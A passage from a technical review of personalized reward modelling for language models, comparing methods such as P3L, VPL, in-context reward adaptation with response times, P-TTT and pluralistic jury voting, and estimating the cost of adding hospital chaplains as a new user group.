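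Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on new people and a new task. They trained it on PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes on chatbot answers, and tested it on LaMP-QA, which contains long questions from people whose earlier questions are also known. Six language models answered the questions, and three advanced models ranked the six using criteria tailored to each person. P-GenRM's ranking had an average correlation of 0.638 with this reference ranking, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training. The difference is tiny, because the correlation between two rankings of six items can change only in steps of about 0.057. Every score in the results is a value that a single such ranking could produce, and P-GenRM's total lead across the three subject areas is one step. The reference ranking also came from language models rather than from the people who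 had asked the questions.

Only Kalra and colleagues report results for the same methods with and without a type of user in the training data. In their robot-arm and driving tasks, they left out each type in turn. The table compares the average percentage accuracy for the omitted types with the accuracy when the training data included every type. Only one of the two versions of P3L was trained with information about who made each comparison.

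| Task | Method | Type in training data | Type left out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | P3L, with identities | 93.0 | 100.0 | +7.0 |
| Arm | P3L, anonymous | 93.5 | 94.3 | +0.8 |
| Arm | VPL | 52.0 | 42.3 | −9.7 |
| Driving | P3L, with identities | 84.9 | 81.3 | −3.6 |
| Driving | P3L, anonymous | 78.7 | 78.0 | −0.7 |
| Driving | VPL | 66.7 | 42.7 | −24.0 |

VPL lost 10 points on one task and 24 on the other. When Cai and colleagues re-ran it on PRISM with people divided at random, it lost only 0.6 points between seen and unseen users. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that a random split may be a weak test of how a method performs on new kinds of people.

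For one missing user type in each task, VPL predicted none of the test choices correctly in any of the five runs. Guessing would get about half of them right, so VPL was consistently inferring the wrong preferences for these users. It may have treated them like a training user with the opposite goal. For another missing type, it predicted every choice correctly. VPL's average accuracy of about 42% is therefore a poor guide to how well it would predict any particular new user's choices.

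P3L's averages barely fell, and in the arm task they rose, even though newcomers there supplied half as many comparisons as in the ordinary test. But some individual results dropped sharply. The version with identities fell from 92.0% to 68.0% for the driver who cared about speed, and the anonymous version fell from 99.3% to 77.3% for one of the arm's targets. All of these figures are rough, because each newcomer had only 10 test comparisons in the driving task and 15 in the arm task, and there were only seven types of newcomer in total.

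Accurate predictions also didn't guarantee a good policy. When the fourth target was missing from training, the anonymous version of P3L predicted all of the newcomer's test choices correctly. Yet the policy trained on its rewards averaged only 15.1 points, compared with 27.4 when the training data included that target. Fifteen comparisons between recorded movements don't cover every movement a policy might try. A language model trained on a newcomer's reward function could have the same problem, since it will write responses unlike any the newcomer has compared.

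## Learning a newcomer's reward from examples in the prompt

PAL and LoRe fit a few weights to each newcomer's comparisons. Sun and colleagues instead propose In-Context Reward Adaptation, in which a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) takes a newcomer's comparisons as part of its input and predicts that person's next choice, with no change to its parameters.

They object that builders of systems with several reward models must choose the set in advance and retrain for newcomers. This is a fair criticism of MaxMin-RLHF but less so of Park and colleagues' design, which they also cite. Their more distinctive claim is that, with the right input, the transformer can adapt to any newcomer, including one unlike anyone in the training data.

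### How past choices become a prediction

Each comparison becomes a list of numbers, φ, which holds the features of the second response minus those of the first. The label z is +1 if the person chose the second response and −1 if they chose the first. Sun and colleagues assume that the features are known and that a person's reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights θ. After N comparisons, the transformer's estimate of the chance that the person prefers the second response in a new pair q is

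σ( (1/N) · Σ z_l φ_l · Uφ_q ), summed over the past comparisons l

Training sets the matrix U using many people's choices, and U then stays fixed. In effect, each of the newcomer's past choices affects the prediction for the new pair, and it has more weight when the options in the two pairs differ in similar ways.

Suppose the features are brevity and technical detail. A newcomer picks a response that is briefer by 1 and rejects one that is more technical by 1. Averaging z times φ over the two comparisons gives (0.5, −0.5). If U multiplies by 4, a response that is briefer by 1 and more technical by 0.5 has a predicted reward 4 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 1.0 higher than the alternative. The newcomer should therefore choose it 73% of the time.

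This formula describes a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different parts of its input, and the linear version leaves out a step that real language models use.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Sun and colleagues say that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data". Their Theorem 2 proves only the much narrower claim that for some populations, features and newcomers, the predicted probabilities stay wrong on every pair, however many comparisons the transformer receives in training and from the newcomer. The newcomer in the theorem could also have come from the training population, so the result isn't specifically about new populations.

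The proof uses one feature, on which the two responses always differ by 1. A person with weight θ picks the response with more of that feature with probability σ(θ). Given unlimited comparisons, the average of z times φ is tanh(θ/2), an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. The predicted gap is therefore U · tanh(θ/2), while the true gap is θ, and no single value of U makes the two gaps equal for everyone.

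In the proof's population, people's chances of picking the response with more of the feature are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes the best U about 2.6. Someone with a weight of 6 picks that response 99.8% of the time, but the transformer predicts 93%. For someone with a weight of 0.5, the true figure is 62% and the transformer predicts 65%. The transformer ranks the correct response higher in both cases, and only its confidence is wrong.

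With several features, the same flattening can reverse a choice. Suppose a chaplain gives gentleness a weight of 6 and brevity a weight of 3, and each past comparison involved a difference of 1 in only one of them. The averages for the two qualities are then proportional to 0.995 and 0.905, so a transformer whose U treats both qualities alike gives them almost equal weight. If a new response is gentler than the alternative by 1 but less brief by 1.5, the chaplain's true gap is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 in its favour, but the transformer predicts that the chaplain will reject it.

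But the choices do contain the missing information. In the one-feature example, if a person picks one side 99.8% of the time, the log odds, ln(0.998 / 0.002), give a weight of about 6. With more features, ordinary logistic regression can recover the weights, provided the feature differences have full rank, meaning that they vary in every direction. Sun and colleagues make this assumption in Theorem 1. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) includes a similar rank condition for a model that also gives each competitor its own strength.

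Sun and colleagues also suggest that people with different weights might be impossible to tell apart by their choices. Under the full-rank assumption this can't happen, because the average that the transformer computes is the slope of a strictly convex function of θ, and so is different for every θ. But a fixed matrix can't recover θ from that average, because it can't undo the S-shaped curve.

*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that deeper transformers can carry out logistic regression on the examples in their input. The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, and the excess error shrinks in proportion to d/N for d features and N examples. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) gives a similar construction based on a faster fitting algorithm. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't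 show that ordinary training will find them.

Zhang and Cao (2026) partly close that gap in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*. In their construction, each layer performs one step of a standard fitting algorithm. They prove that training a single layer and then applying it repeatedly produces such a transformer, and that it also works on data unlike its training data. Their labels contain no noise, though, whereas people sometimes contradict themselves. Theorem 2 therefore limits only a single linear layer with a fixed readout, and it leaves open whether a deeper model could learn a newcomer's reward from choices alone.

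### Reading strength from speed

Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts at an average speed v, equal to the reward gap, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses the second response when the total reaches +½ and the first when it reaches −½. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) explains that this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model if we discard the times.

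The average distance the total travels equals its drift speed multiplied by the average time. Since the total always finishes at +½ or −½, its average end point is half the average choice. This gives

½ · mean(z) = v · mean(t), so v = mean(z) / (2 · mean(t))

The result is the reward gap itself, without the S-shaped curve, so a fixed matrix is now enough. Decision times are most useful when choices are nearly unanimous. If the reward gap rises from 3 to 6, the higher-reward response's share of choices grows only from 95% to 99.8%, but the average decision time falls from 0.151 to 0.083 in the model's units.

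The formula needs averages, which a single answer from one person can't provide. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that K people with identical reward weights all judge every pair, and they average these people's choices and response times before passing them to the transformer. The guarantee for newcomers becomes exact only as K and the numbers of training and newcomer comparisons all grow. This assumption requires the groups that the method was supposed to avoid. To serve one new chaplain, the hospital would need several other people with the same tastes, and it would have to know that they shared those tastes before learning what the tastes are.

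Dividing a single person's choice by twice their response time doesn't work as well, because very fast answers produce very large values. Under the drift-diffusion model, the result overstates a tiny reward gap by about 83% on average and a gap of 6 by about 33%. The matrix U could correct a constant exaggeration, but not one that depends on the strength of the preference.

Response times would also be less useful in large groups. If many people with identical rewards judge the same pair, the log odds of their votes already equal the reward gap. Response times remain useful in small groups, where a unanimous vote would imply an infinite gap.

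In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) avoid matching people by type. They replace 1/(2t) with a weight that, when multiplied by the choice, averages exactly to each person's reward gap. With the thresholds above, the weight is close to 1/(2t) − 2 for quick answers. One timed choice from each of many anonymous people then gives an unbiased estimate of their average reward gap, even if they disagree. The weight depends on how much evidence people require before deciding. Echenique and colleagues estimate this threshold from the response times, assuming it is the same for everyone.

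They aim for the population average, which could give the hospital one reward function for all its chaplains. In principle, the corrected weight could also replace Sun and colleagues' averaging and let a transformer learn from a single newcomer's timed choices. Neither team tested this combination.

### Why chatbot answers are hard to time

Some evidence suggests that response times carry useful information. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites earlier work in which they improved predictions of unseen choices. But the total time includes more than making the decision. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) adds a fixed period for taking in the question before evidence for a choice starts to build up.

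Reading two long chatbot answers could take a minute or more. If reading takes far longer than deciding, dividing by the total time is almost the same as dividing by a constant, so the transformer is in effect using only the choices. Long answers also take longer to read than short ones, so unless the developer corrects for this, preferences between long answers will look weaker than equally strong preferences between short ones.

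People also differ in caution. Suppose two people choose with the same probabilities, but one needs twice as much evidence before deciding. In the drift-diffusion model, that person takes four times as long, so the formula estimates their preferences to be a quarter as strong. Their ranking of responses stays the same, but the predictions for them are too uncertain, and they count for less when a group's reward gaps are averaged.

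Response times should be fairly easy to collect. According to *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), researchers can recover them from time stamps even in experiments that weren't designed to study them. However, Echenique and colleagues point out that the standard preference datasets for language models don't include response times.

### Results with and without times

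Sun and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people and on real food choices. In the simulation, they trained both the simplified transformer and GPT-2 on users whose reward weights came from two clusters, then tested them on new users whose weights came from a third. In the food data, 42 people each made between 60 and 200 choices between two pairs of foods, and received one food at random from the pair they picked. The researchers treated a small set of these participants as the new type and trained GPT-2 on the rest. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

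| Test | No times, familiar type | No times, new type | With times, familiar type | With times, new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one linear layer | 93.6 | 78.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 | 92.5 | 69.4 | 90.5 | 87.5 |
| Food, 4 examples | 60.6 | 58.1 | 63.3 | 60.5 |
| Food, 8 examples | 67.9 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 66.7 |
| Food, 16 examples | 67.5 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 70.5 |

In the simulation, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy by 18 points on types that really were new and lowered it by two points on familiar ones. But the simulated times came from the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, and they included no reading time.

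The theorem also doesn't explain why GPT-2 did so badly without times, since GPT-2 has 12 layers. A more likely reason is that it trained on only two clusters of people. It could do well on them by identifying which cluster a person belonged to, without learning a general way to infer reward weights. Training on a much wider range of simulated people might have fixed this without times. Sun and colleagues didn't try that, nor did they compare their transformers with the most informative baseline, a logistic regression fitted to each newcomer's examples.

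The gains on food choices are smaller. With 16 examples, times raised accuracy on new people from 63.1% to 70.5% and almost closed the gap with familiar people. With four examples, they raised it by only 2.4 points and didn't narrow the gap.

The food test is also much easier than it looks. Each participant had already rated every food from −10 to 10, and the features given to GPT-2 were that person's ratings, plus their squares and product. GPT-2 therefore had to learn only how a newcomer combined two known ratings when the outcome was uncertain, not whether they liked crisps or chocolate. The newcomers also came from the same study as the training participants, so they were new users but not a new population.

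### Examples whose labels barely matter

In-context learning also has a more basic problem, which doesn't depend on Theorem 2. A model can use the examples in its prompt without relying much on which response the person preferred. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to read a user's past comparisons, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The swapped labels describe someone with the opposite tastes, yet the models kept 85.95% of their originally correct predictions.

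On one dataset, adding examples to the prompt raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48.44% to 97.06%, but its accuracy on test data was only 53.33%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a user from the questions they have asked before. That kind of shortcut would not help with a newcomer.

Their alternative, P-TTT, temporarily changes some of the network's weights for each user. For every past comparison, it subtracts the network's internal features for the rejected response from those for the chosen one, and adds a multiple of the difference to these weights. A new response then scores higher if it resembles the user's earlier choices. The table shows test accuracy on three sets of simulated users, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the base model. Meta Reward Modeling is Cai and colleagues' method.

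| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 49.88 | 58.35 | 48.83 |
| Examples in the prompt | 53.33 | 60.46 | 51.05 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.55 | 59.40 | 58.23 |
| P-TTT | 75.40 | 64.00 | 61.27 |

Swapping the labels changed 77.81% of P-TTT's correct predictions, compared with 14.05% for models that read the examples in the prompt. P-TTT's update is very close to the formula in Sun and colleagues' theorem, because it scores a new response using past choices weighted by similarity, without response times. The main difference is that P-TTT learns its features. Its lead suggests that, at least for small models and simulated users, failure to connect labels with responses has been a bigger obstacle than the flattening of strong preferences. The main results don't separate new kinds of user from familiar ones, so they provide little evidence about new populations.

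### Adding a measure of confidence

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, a paper at ICML 2026, keep the examples in the prompt but change what the reward model produces. Their method, Variational In-Context Reward Modeling, gives each response two numbers: a utility u and a confidence score s. For two responses A and B, it computes

μ = σ(u_A − u_B) and τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1

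where softplus is a function that turns any number into a positive one. The model's belief about the chance that the person prefers A is then a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, with mean μ. A larger τ makes the distribution narrower. With μ at 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.16 when τ is 5 and 0.06 when τ is 50.

Training rewards the model for predicting the recorded choice and penalises it for moving away from a flat distribution, in which every probability is equally likely. The penalty shrinks with more examples in the prompt. At the researchers' preferred setting, the loss on a single comparison is lowest when μ is 92% with one example and 99.4% with 16. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing μ towards 100% in both cases.

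Hong and colleagues trained the model on a pooled preference dataset, giving it up to 16 other comparisons from the data as examples. On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, its average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. That is only about as accurate as an ordinary reward model that uses no examples, which scored 70.2%.

A more relevant test reversed the labels in two datasets about safe and honest answers. Given enough reversed examples, the model followed the reversed standard in up to 89% of test pairs, which an ordinary reward model can't do. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that swapping labels had little effect. Their models had one billion parameters or fewer, while these had three or four billion. Reversing a single standard such as safety also gives a much clearer signal than one person's mixed tastes.

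The researchers also reversed only a fraction of the examples and measured how often the model followed the reversed standard on pairs of answers to moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, the percentage of pairs on which it did so differed from the percentage of examples reversed by 7.6 points on average. However, this measure can penalize a model that correctly infers the preferences of a divided group. If 30% of the examples are reversed, a model gets a perfect score by choosing the reversed answer on 30% of the pairs. A model that correctly inferred a 70% preference for the original answer on every pair would choose that answer every time and have an error of 30 points.

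The method seems to work because of the penalty. In a similar test on safety data with 32 examples, the average error was 26 points for an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with examples in the prompt, 25 for the Beta version without the penalty, and 10 for the full method.

Hong and colleagues also gave the reward model eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and used its scores to train a policy, Qwen3-1.7B. The policy solved 53.8% of problems on a standard test, compared with 51.4% after training with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% after training with a program that checked the final answers. So a few examples can specify a reward good enough to train on, but the policy still has to be trained. None of the experiments involved a new population of people. They varied the subject, the mix of goals or the direction of the labels, and reversing the labels only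 produces the opposite of a familiar standard.

### Steering a model's internal activity

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Chai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that conveys labelled examples to a language model through its internal activity instead of the prompt, without changing its parameters. The method runs the model on the examples and records the average activity of its attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer. It then searches for the heads most useful for judging responses by the chosen criterion. To score a new response, it replaces the activity of those heads with the recorded averages, asks the model whether the response meets the criterion, and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward.

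In a 2025 preprint, Chai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a judge on RewardBench. The model scored 71.97% without examples, 74.56% with eight examples in the prompt and 77.24% when steered with up to 130 examples. Steering with 12 examples achieved most of that gain, scoring 76.06%. Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters on 130 examples gave only 73.56%.

The largest gains were on a new benchmark of biased answers. In one part, the wrong answer is longer than the right one, and the unsteered model chose correctly only 1.41% of the time. Eight examples in the prompt raised this to 8.70%, and steering with 80 examples raised it to 78.37%. The method can evidently correct a specific fault in a reward model with very little data, but these tests cover criteria and biases rather than people.

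Chai and colleagues expect steering to work best for narrow, well-specified criteria, because a few examples can show what counts as unsafe but not what makes for good mathematics in general. A preference for gentle replies to grieving families might be narrow enough. The language model probably already represents tone, even if no nurse or doctor in the training data cared about it. That would avoid the main obstacle for PAL and for Park and colleagues' design. A chaplain's tastes across every subject would be much harder to capture in one set of averages.

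## What it costs to add a new population

Putting a newcomer's comparisons in the reward model's prompt saves the developer from training another reward model. The developer still has to find the newcomers and collect their comparisons, get the policy to act on the new reward, and check that the change hasn't made answers worse for existing groups. With small models, computing can cost less than any of this other work.

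### Four costs

The number of comparisons needed from a new population depends on how much the system still has to learn. In the Reddit test by Chen and colleagues, the best version of PAL gained less than half a point of accuracy when newcomers supplied 100 comparisons instead of ten, since it only had to place them between two tastes it had already learned. A separate reward model has to learn the new taste from scratch, and Park and colleagues used more than 5,000 training comparisons from each Reddit worker. The choice of response pairs also matters, because the hospital's chaplains can't show that they care about tone if no pair differs in it.

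Chen and colleagues report training PAL's image reward model, whose small networks had about 6 million trainable parameters, on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. PickScore, the rival image model, has about a billion parameters, and its developers trained it on eight A100s, which are data-centre cards. PAL's Reddit training run took about an hour on one RTX 4090.

Adding a person to PAL means fitting only K weights, one for each prototype. Adding a prototype also requires relatively few trainable parameters. The small PAL-B model for Reddit had 1.6 million with one prototype and 2.4 million with two. But the large frozen model underneath still has to process every image or text, so PAL saves much more computation in training than in use.

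Training a policy usually takes more compute than training a reward model, because the policy has to write many answers for the reward model to score. A system with one policy for everyone, such as MaxMin-RLHF, has to retrain that policy whenever a group joins, while a system with one policy per group only has to train one more. Blending existing policies avoids the extra training, but only for new groups whose reward is roughly a mix of the existing ones.

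Checking whether the new policy is worse for earlier groups can cost more than the rest of the process of adding a new group. Suppose members of an earlier group prefer the new policy's answers to the old policy's only 45% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 780 comparisons from that group, or about 7,800 across ten groups. A developer who leaves the earlier groups' reward functions and policies unchanged can skip this check.

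### Cheaper ways to adapt the reward model

LoRe fits each newcomer's weights from scratch. Meta Reward Modeling, the method of Cai and colleagues, also gives each person a weighted sum of shared reward functions, but it learns starting weights that need only a small adjustment for each person. It uses 10% of each training user's comparisons to adjust the weights and 90% to test the result:

w_i = w_0 − α · (slope of the loss on the first 10% of person i's comparisons)

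Here w_0 is the shared starting point and α sets the size of the step. Training changes w_0 and the reward functions so that the adjusted weights predict the other 90% better. To fit a newcomer's weights, the method also starts at w_0 and takes one or a few steps, using all of the newcomer's comparisons.

Training gives more weight to people whose preferences the adjusted model predicts badly. It multiplies each person's loss L by σ((L − τ) / 0.5), where τ is the median loss in the current batch. In a batch of two people with losses of 0.9 and 0.4, τ is 0.65 and the multipliers are 0.62 and 0.38.

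On new PRISM users, removing the learned starting point lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 63.1%, and removing the extra weight on difficult users lowered it to 64.5%. The full method beat the pooled model by only 0.7 points here. Its lead was slightly larger in the earlier comparison, but there it used features from a newer version of Skywork-Reward than most of the competing methods did.

Every method improved as newcomers supplied more comparisons, and Meta Reward Modeling stayed ahead throughout. LoRe improved noticeably only when newcomers supplied many. But it isn't clear how much of Meta Reward Modeling's advantage comes from personal weights. In the reported setup, adaptation takes one step of Adam, a standard training algorithm. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.001 for PRISM. Unless the shared functions produce very large scores, a step that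 small would change few rankings, so much of the gain could come from better shared functions.

Cai and colleagues compare how many parameters each method needs as the number of users grows. The total rises steadily for PAL and LoRe and stays constant for VPL. Meta Reward Modeling's total also rises but remains the smallest in their comparison. The growth adds little storage, since a million users with two weights each need about 8 megabytes.

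*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adds a new user without fitting any parameters to them. It learns an embedding for each existing user from links between users and the responses they preferred or rejected. A newcomer's embedding is a weighted average of the embeddings of existing users who preferred some of the same responses. Users whose predicted preferences match the newcomer's choices get the most weight.

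In a test with 10,000 simulated training users in four groups, CoPL predicted new users' choices with 61.6% accuracy after 16 comparisons from each. A pooled model scored 55.7%, and separate reward models trained on each group's full set of labels scored 61.3%. CoPL computes a new user's embedding by averaging existing users' embeddings, and fitting it by ordinary training instead lowered accuracy to 59.2%. But the new users came from the same four groups as the training users, so the test didn't measure accuracy on a new population, and an average of existing embeddings can't fall outside their convex hull. New users also have to judge some of the same responses as existing users, which may be impractical if those responses are about discharge letters and the new users are chaplains.

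*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) adapts only a router, a small network that weights 20 reward functions, or "experts", according to the prompt. Ordinary training makes the experts behave almost identically, so reweighting them achieves little. The researchers therefore added penalties that push the router to use few experts for each prompt but all of them across the data, and that keep the experts' judgments uncorrelated.

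They then gave the system 50 examples of an unfamiliar criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. Updating the router raised average accuracy by 25.8 points, to 72.1%. Without the penalties, the gain was 9.6 points, to 53.5%. Five examples were enough for a gain of about 14 points. The penalties reduced accuracy on general preferences by about one point. These were single criteria, however, and the gain for PersonalLLM's simulated users was only 2.5 points. The router's weights also can't be negative, so it could fit chaplains' preferences only if some expert already favoured gentle answers.

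### Using a new reward without retraining the policy

The simplest way to use an adapted reward model is best-of-N selection. The unchanged policy generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. With N = 16, the system generates 16 answers for every one it shows.

This method can only select from answers the policy already writes. If 5% of its answers are gentle enough for the chaplains, a batch of 16 will include at least one such answer 56% of the time. A batch of 64 will include one 96% of the time, but takes four times the compute.

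Reward-guided decoding uses the reward model while the policy is still generating an answer. In one version, the reward model scores the partial answer that each of several candidate next tokens would produce. With 20 candidates for each of 500 tokens, this takes 10,000 scores per answer, although the system can reuse most of its computation from one token to the next. A simpler version generates several candidates for each short passage and keeps the best. With eight candidates per passage, the policy generates eight times as much text.

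In both versions, the reward model has to score unfinished text sensibly, which it doesn't necessarily learn from training on complete answers. PAL's Reddit models may be better suited to this, because their training loss compared the two summaries at every token and gave later tokens more weight. Chen and colleagues suggest using PAL for best-of-N selection and guided decoding, but their experiments measured only how well it predicts choices.

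### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment is a complete system built around selecting among finished answers. It is meant to avoid value lock-in, in which an AI system keeps applying the values of its original annotators after society's values have changed. Freedman asks readers to imagine an AI built in 1956 with its creators' values and used as widely as language models are today.

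Developers could repeat the whole alignment process whenever values change, but collecting preferences and training large models are expensive, so Freedman expects them to postpone realignment or skip it. This is plausible for an organisation like the hospital, which might adapt a model once and rely on it for years. It is less plausible for AI companies that train new models every few months, because they could add new people's comparisons to the next training run. Freedman calls the system's updates "orders of magnitude cheaper than retraining" but reports no measured costs.

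The system has three stages:

1. Learn a set of shared reward functions and each person's weights on them, as in LoRe but with negative weights allowed.
2. For each question, have a language model write several varied answers. A "jury" of personal reward models ranks the answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman calls this democratic filtering.
3. From time to time, ask new people a small selection of the original questions. Fit their weights with the shared functions frozen, and add their reward models to the pool of possible jurors.

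The main voting rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place rankings. Freedman chose it because language models often generate nearly identical answers, which don't split the vote under this rule.

In the experiments, each simulated annotator made 20 comparisons. Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to questions about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers, and two separate instances of the model rated them on the six moral concerns that served as reward functions. On women's rights, the sixteenth-century jury chose an answer opposing equal rights, the twentieth-century jury chose a gradual extension of the vote, and the twenty-first-century jury chose identical rights without conditions.

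Single-century juries chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases. Juries with ten members from each century did so for only one question of three. On women's rights, the mixed jury usually chose the sixteenth-century answer under instant-runoff voting and the twentieth-century answer under Borda count. Freedman acknowledges that the single-century results largely follow from weights set by hand. One of those results is plainly unrealistic, since the twentieth-century jury's most frequent choice on witchcraft under every rule was that magistrates should punish witches.

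A group with its own reward model may also have no influence on the answer, because juries choose it by vote. If chaplains are 2% of staff and the hospital draws 30 jurors at random, 55% of juries will have no chaplain. Even when a jury includes one, the other jurors can outvote the chaplain on a question that only chaplains ask, and everybody gets the winning answer.

To keep up with gradual change, Freedman proposes recruiting the same number of new people in each period and keeping only the jurors from the latest ω periods. The distance between the jury's values and the current population's is then at most

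error in the fitted weights + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

where δ is the largest shift in the population's values during one period. With a window of five periods and δ at 0.1, the last term is 0.2. A shorter window reduces this term but leaves fewer jurors, which increases the sampling error. With six reward functions, the expected sampling error shrinks so slowly that halving it could take more than 32 times as many jurors.

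This method responds slowly to a new group. If chaplains rise from 0% to 10% of users in one period, a five-period pool will at first contain only about 2% chaplains. The bound also describes each person by the closest weights that the frozen reward functions allow, so a jury that ignored tone completely could have an error of zero.

### An eleventh group at the hospital

Suppose the hospital already serves ten groups and wants to add 50 chaplains. The prices, times and quantities below are assumptions, two of them based on published experiments:

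- A comparison takes two minutes of somebody's time and costs $1.
- An hour on one graphics card costs $2. Training a full reward model takes eight cards for four hours, and training a small policy takes eight cards for a day.
- A full reward model needs 5,000 comparisons. The cluster model and the personal weights need 20 from each chaplain, as in Freedman's simulation. The prompt needs 16 from each.
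- Training the cluster model takes one card an hour, as PAL's Reddit run did.
- An answer has 500 tokens and costs 0.1 cents to write. Reading a token costs a tenth as much as writing one.

The hospital uses the full reward model to train a single policy for all eleven groups, so it has to retrain that policy and recheck it on the ten old groups. The cluster model adds one reward function to a frozen representation and has a separate policy. The other two methods keep the existing policy and select the best of 16 responses.

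| Method | Labels | Reward training | Policy training | Checks | Total | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward model | $5,000 | $64 | $384 | $7,800 | $13,248 | none |
| Cluster model | $1,000 | $2 | $384 | none | $1,386 | none |
| Personal weights | $1,000 | under $1 | none | none | about $1,000 | 1.7 cents |
| Examples in the prompt | $800 | none | none | none | $800 | 1.7 to 6.8 cents |

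The last method costs 6.8 cents per answer if the reward model reprocesses all 16 pairs of example answers for every score, and close to 1.7 cents if the system processes the pairs once and stores the result.

More than half of the first bill is for checks that are needed only because all the groups share a policy. A full reward model with a separate policy for the chaplains would cost $5,448. Computing is a small part of every total, but training a very large policy could cost more than everything else combined.

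Best-of-16 selection is cheap to set up, but it adds about $8 a day if the chaplains ask 500 questions a day. At that rate, training them a separate policy would pay for itself within seven weeks. Personal weights and prompts require new comparisons from every chaplain who joins later, while the cluster model could serve a new chaplain immediately.

The table leaves out the cost of finding people, because the hospital already knows who its chaplains are. A company entering a new country might spend more on recruiting a representative sample than on anything in the table.

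The cheaper methods also work only if the frozen parts of the system represent tone. If they don't, retraining them makes the $7,800 check necessary again. The hospital can test for this early by collecting 20 comparisons from each chaplain, fitting weights to 15 of those comparisons and testing on the other five. The 250 test comparisons give a standard error of about 3 points, enough to detect a complete failure but not a small shortfall. If the weights predict the chaplains' choices no better than a pooled model, the hospital can reuse all 1,000 comparisons to start training a full reward model.
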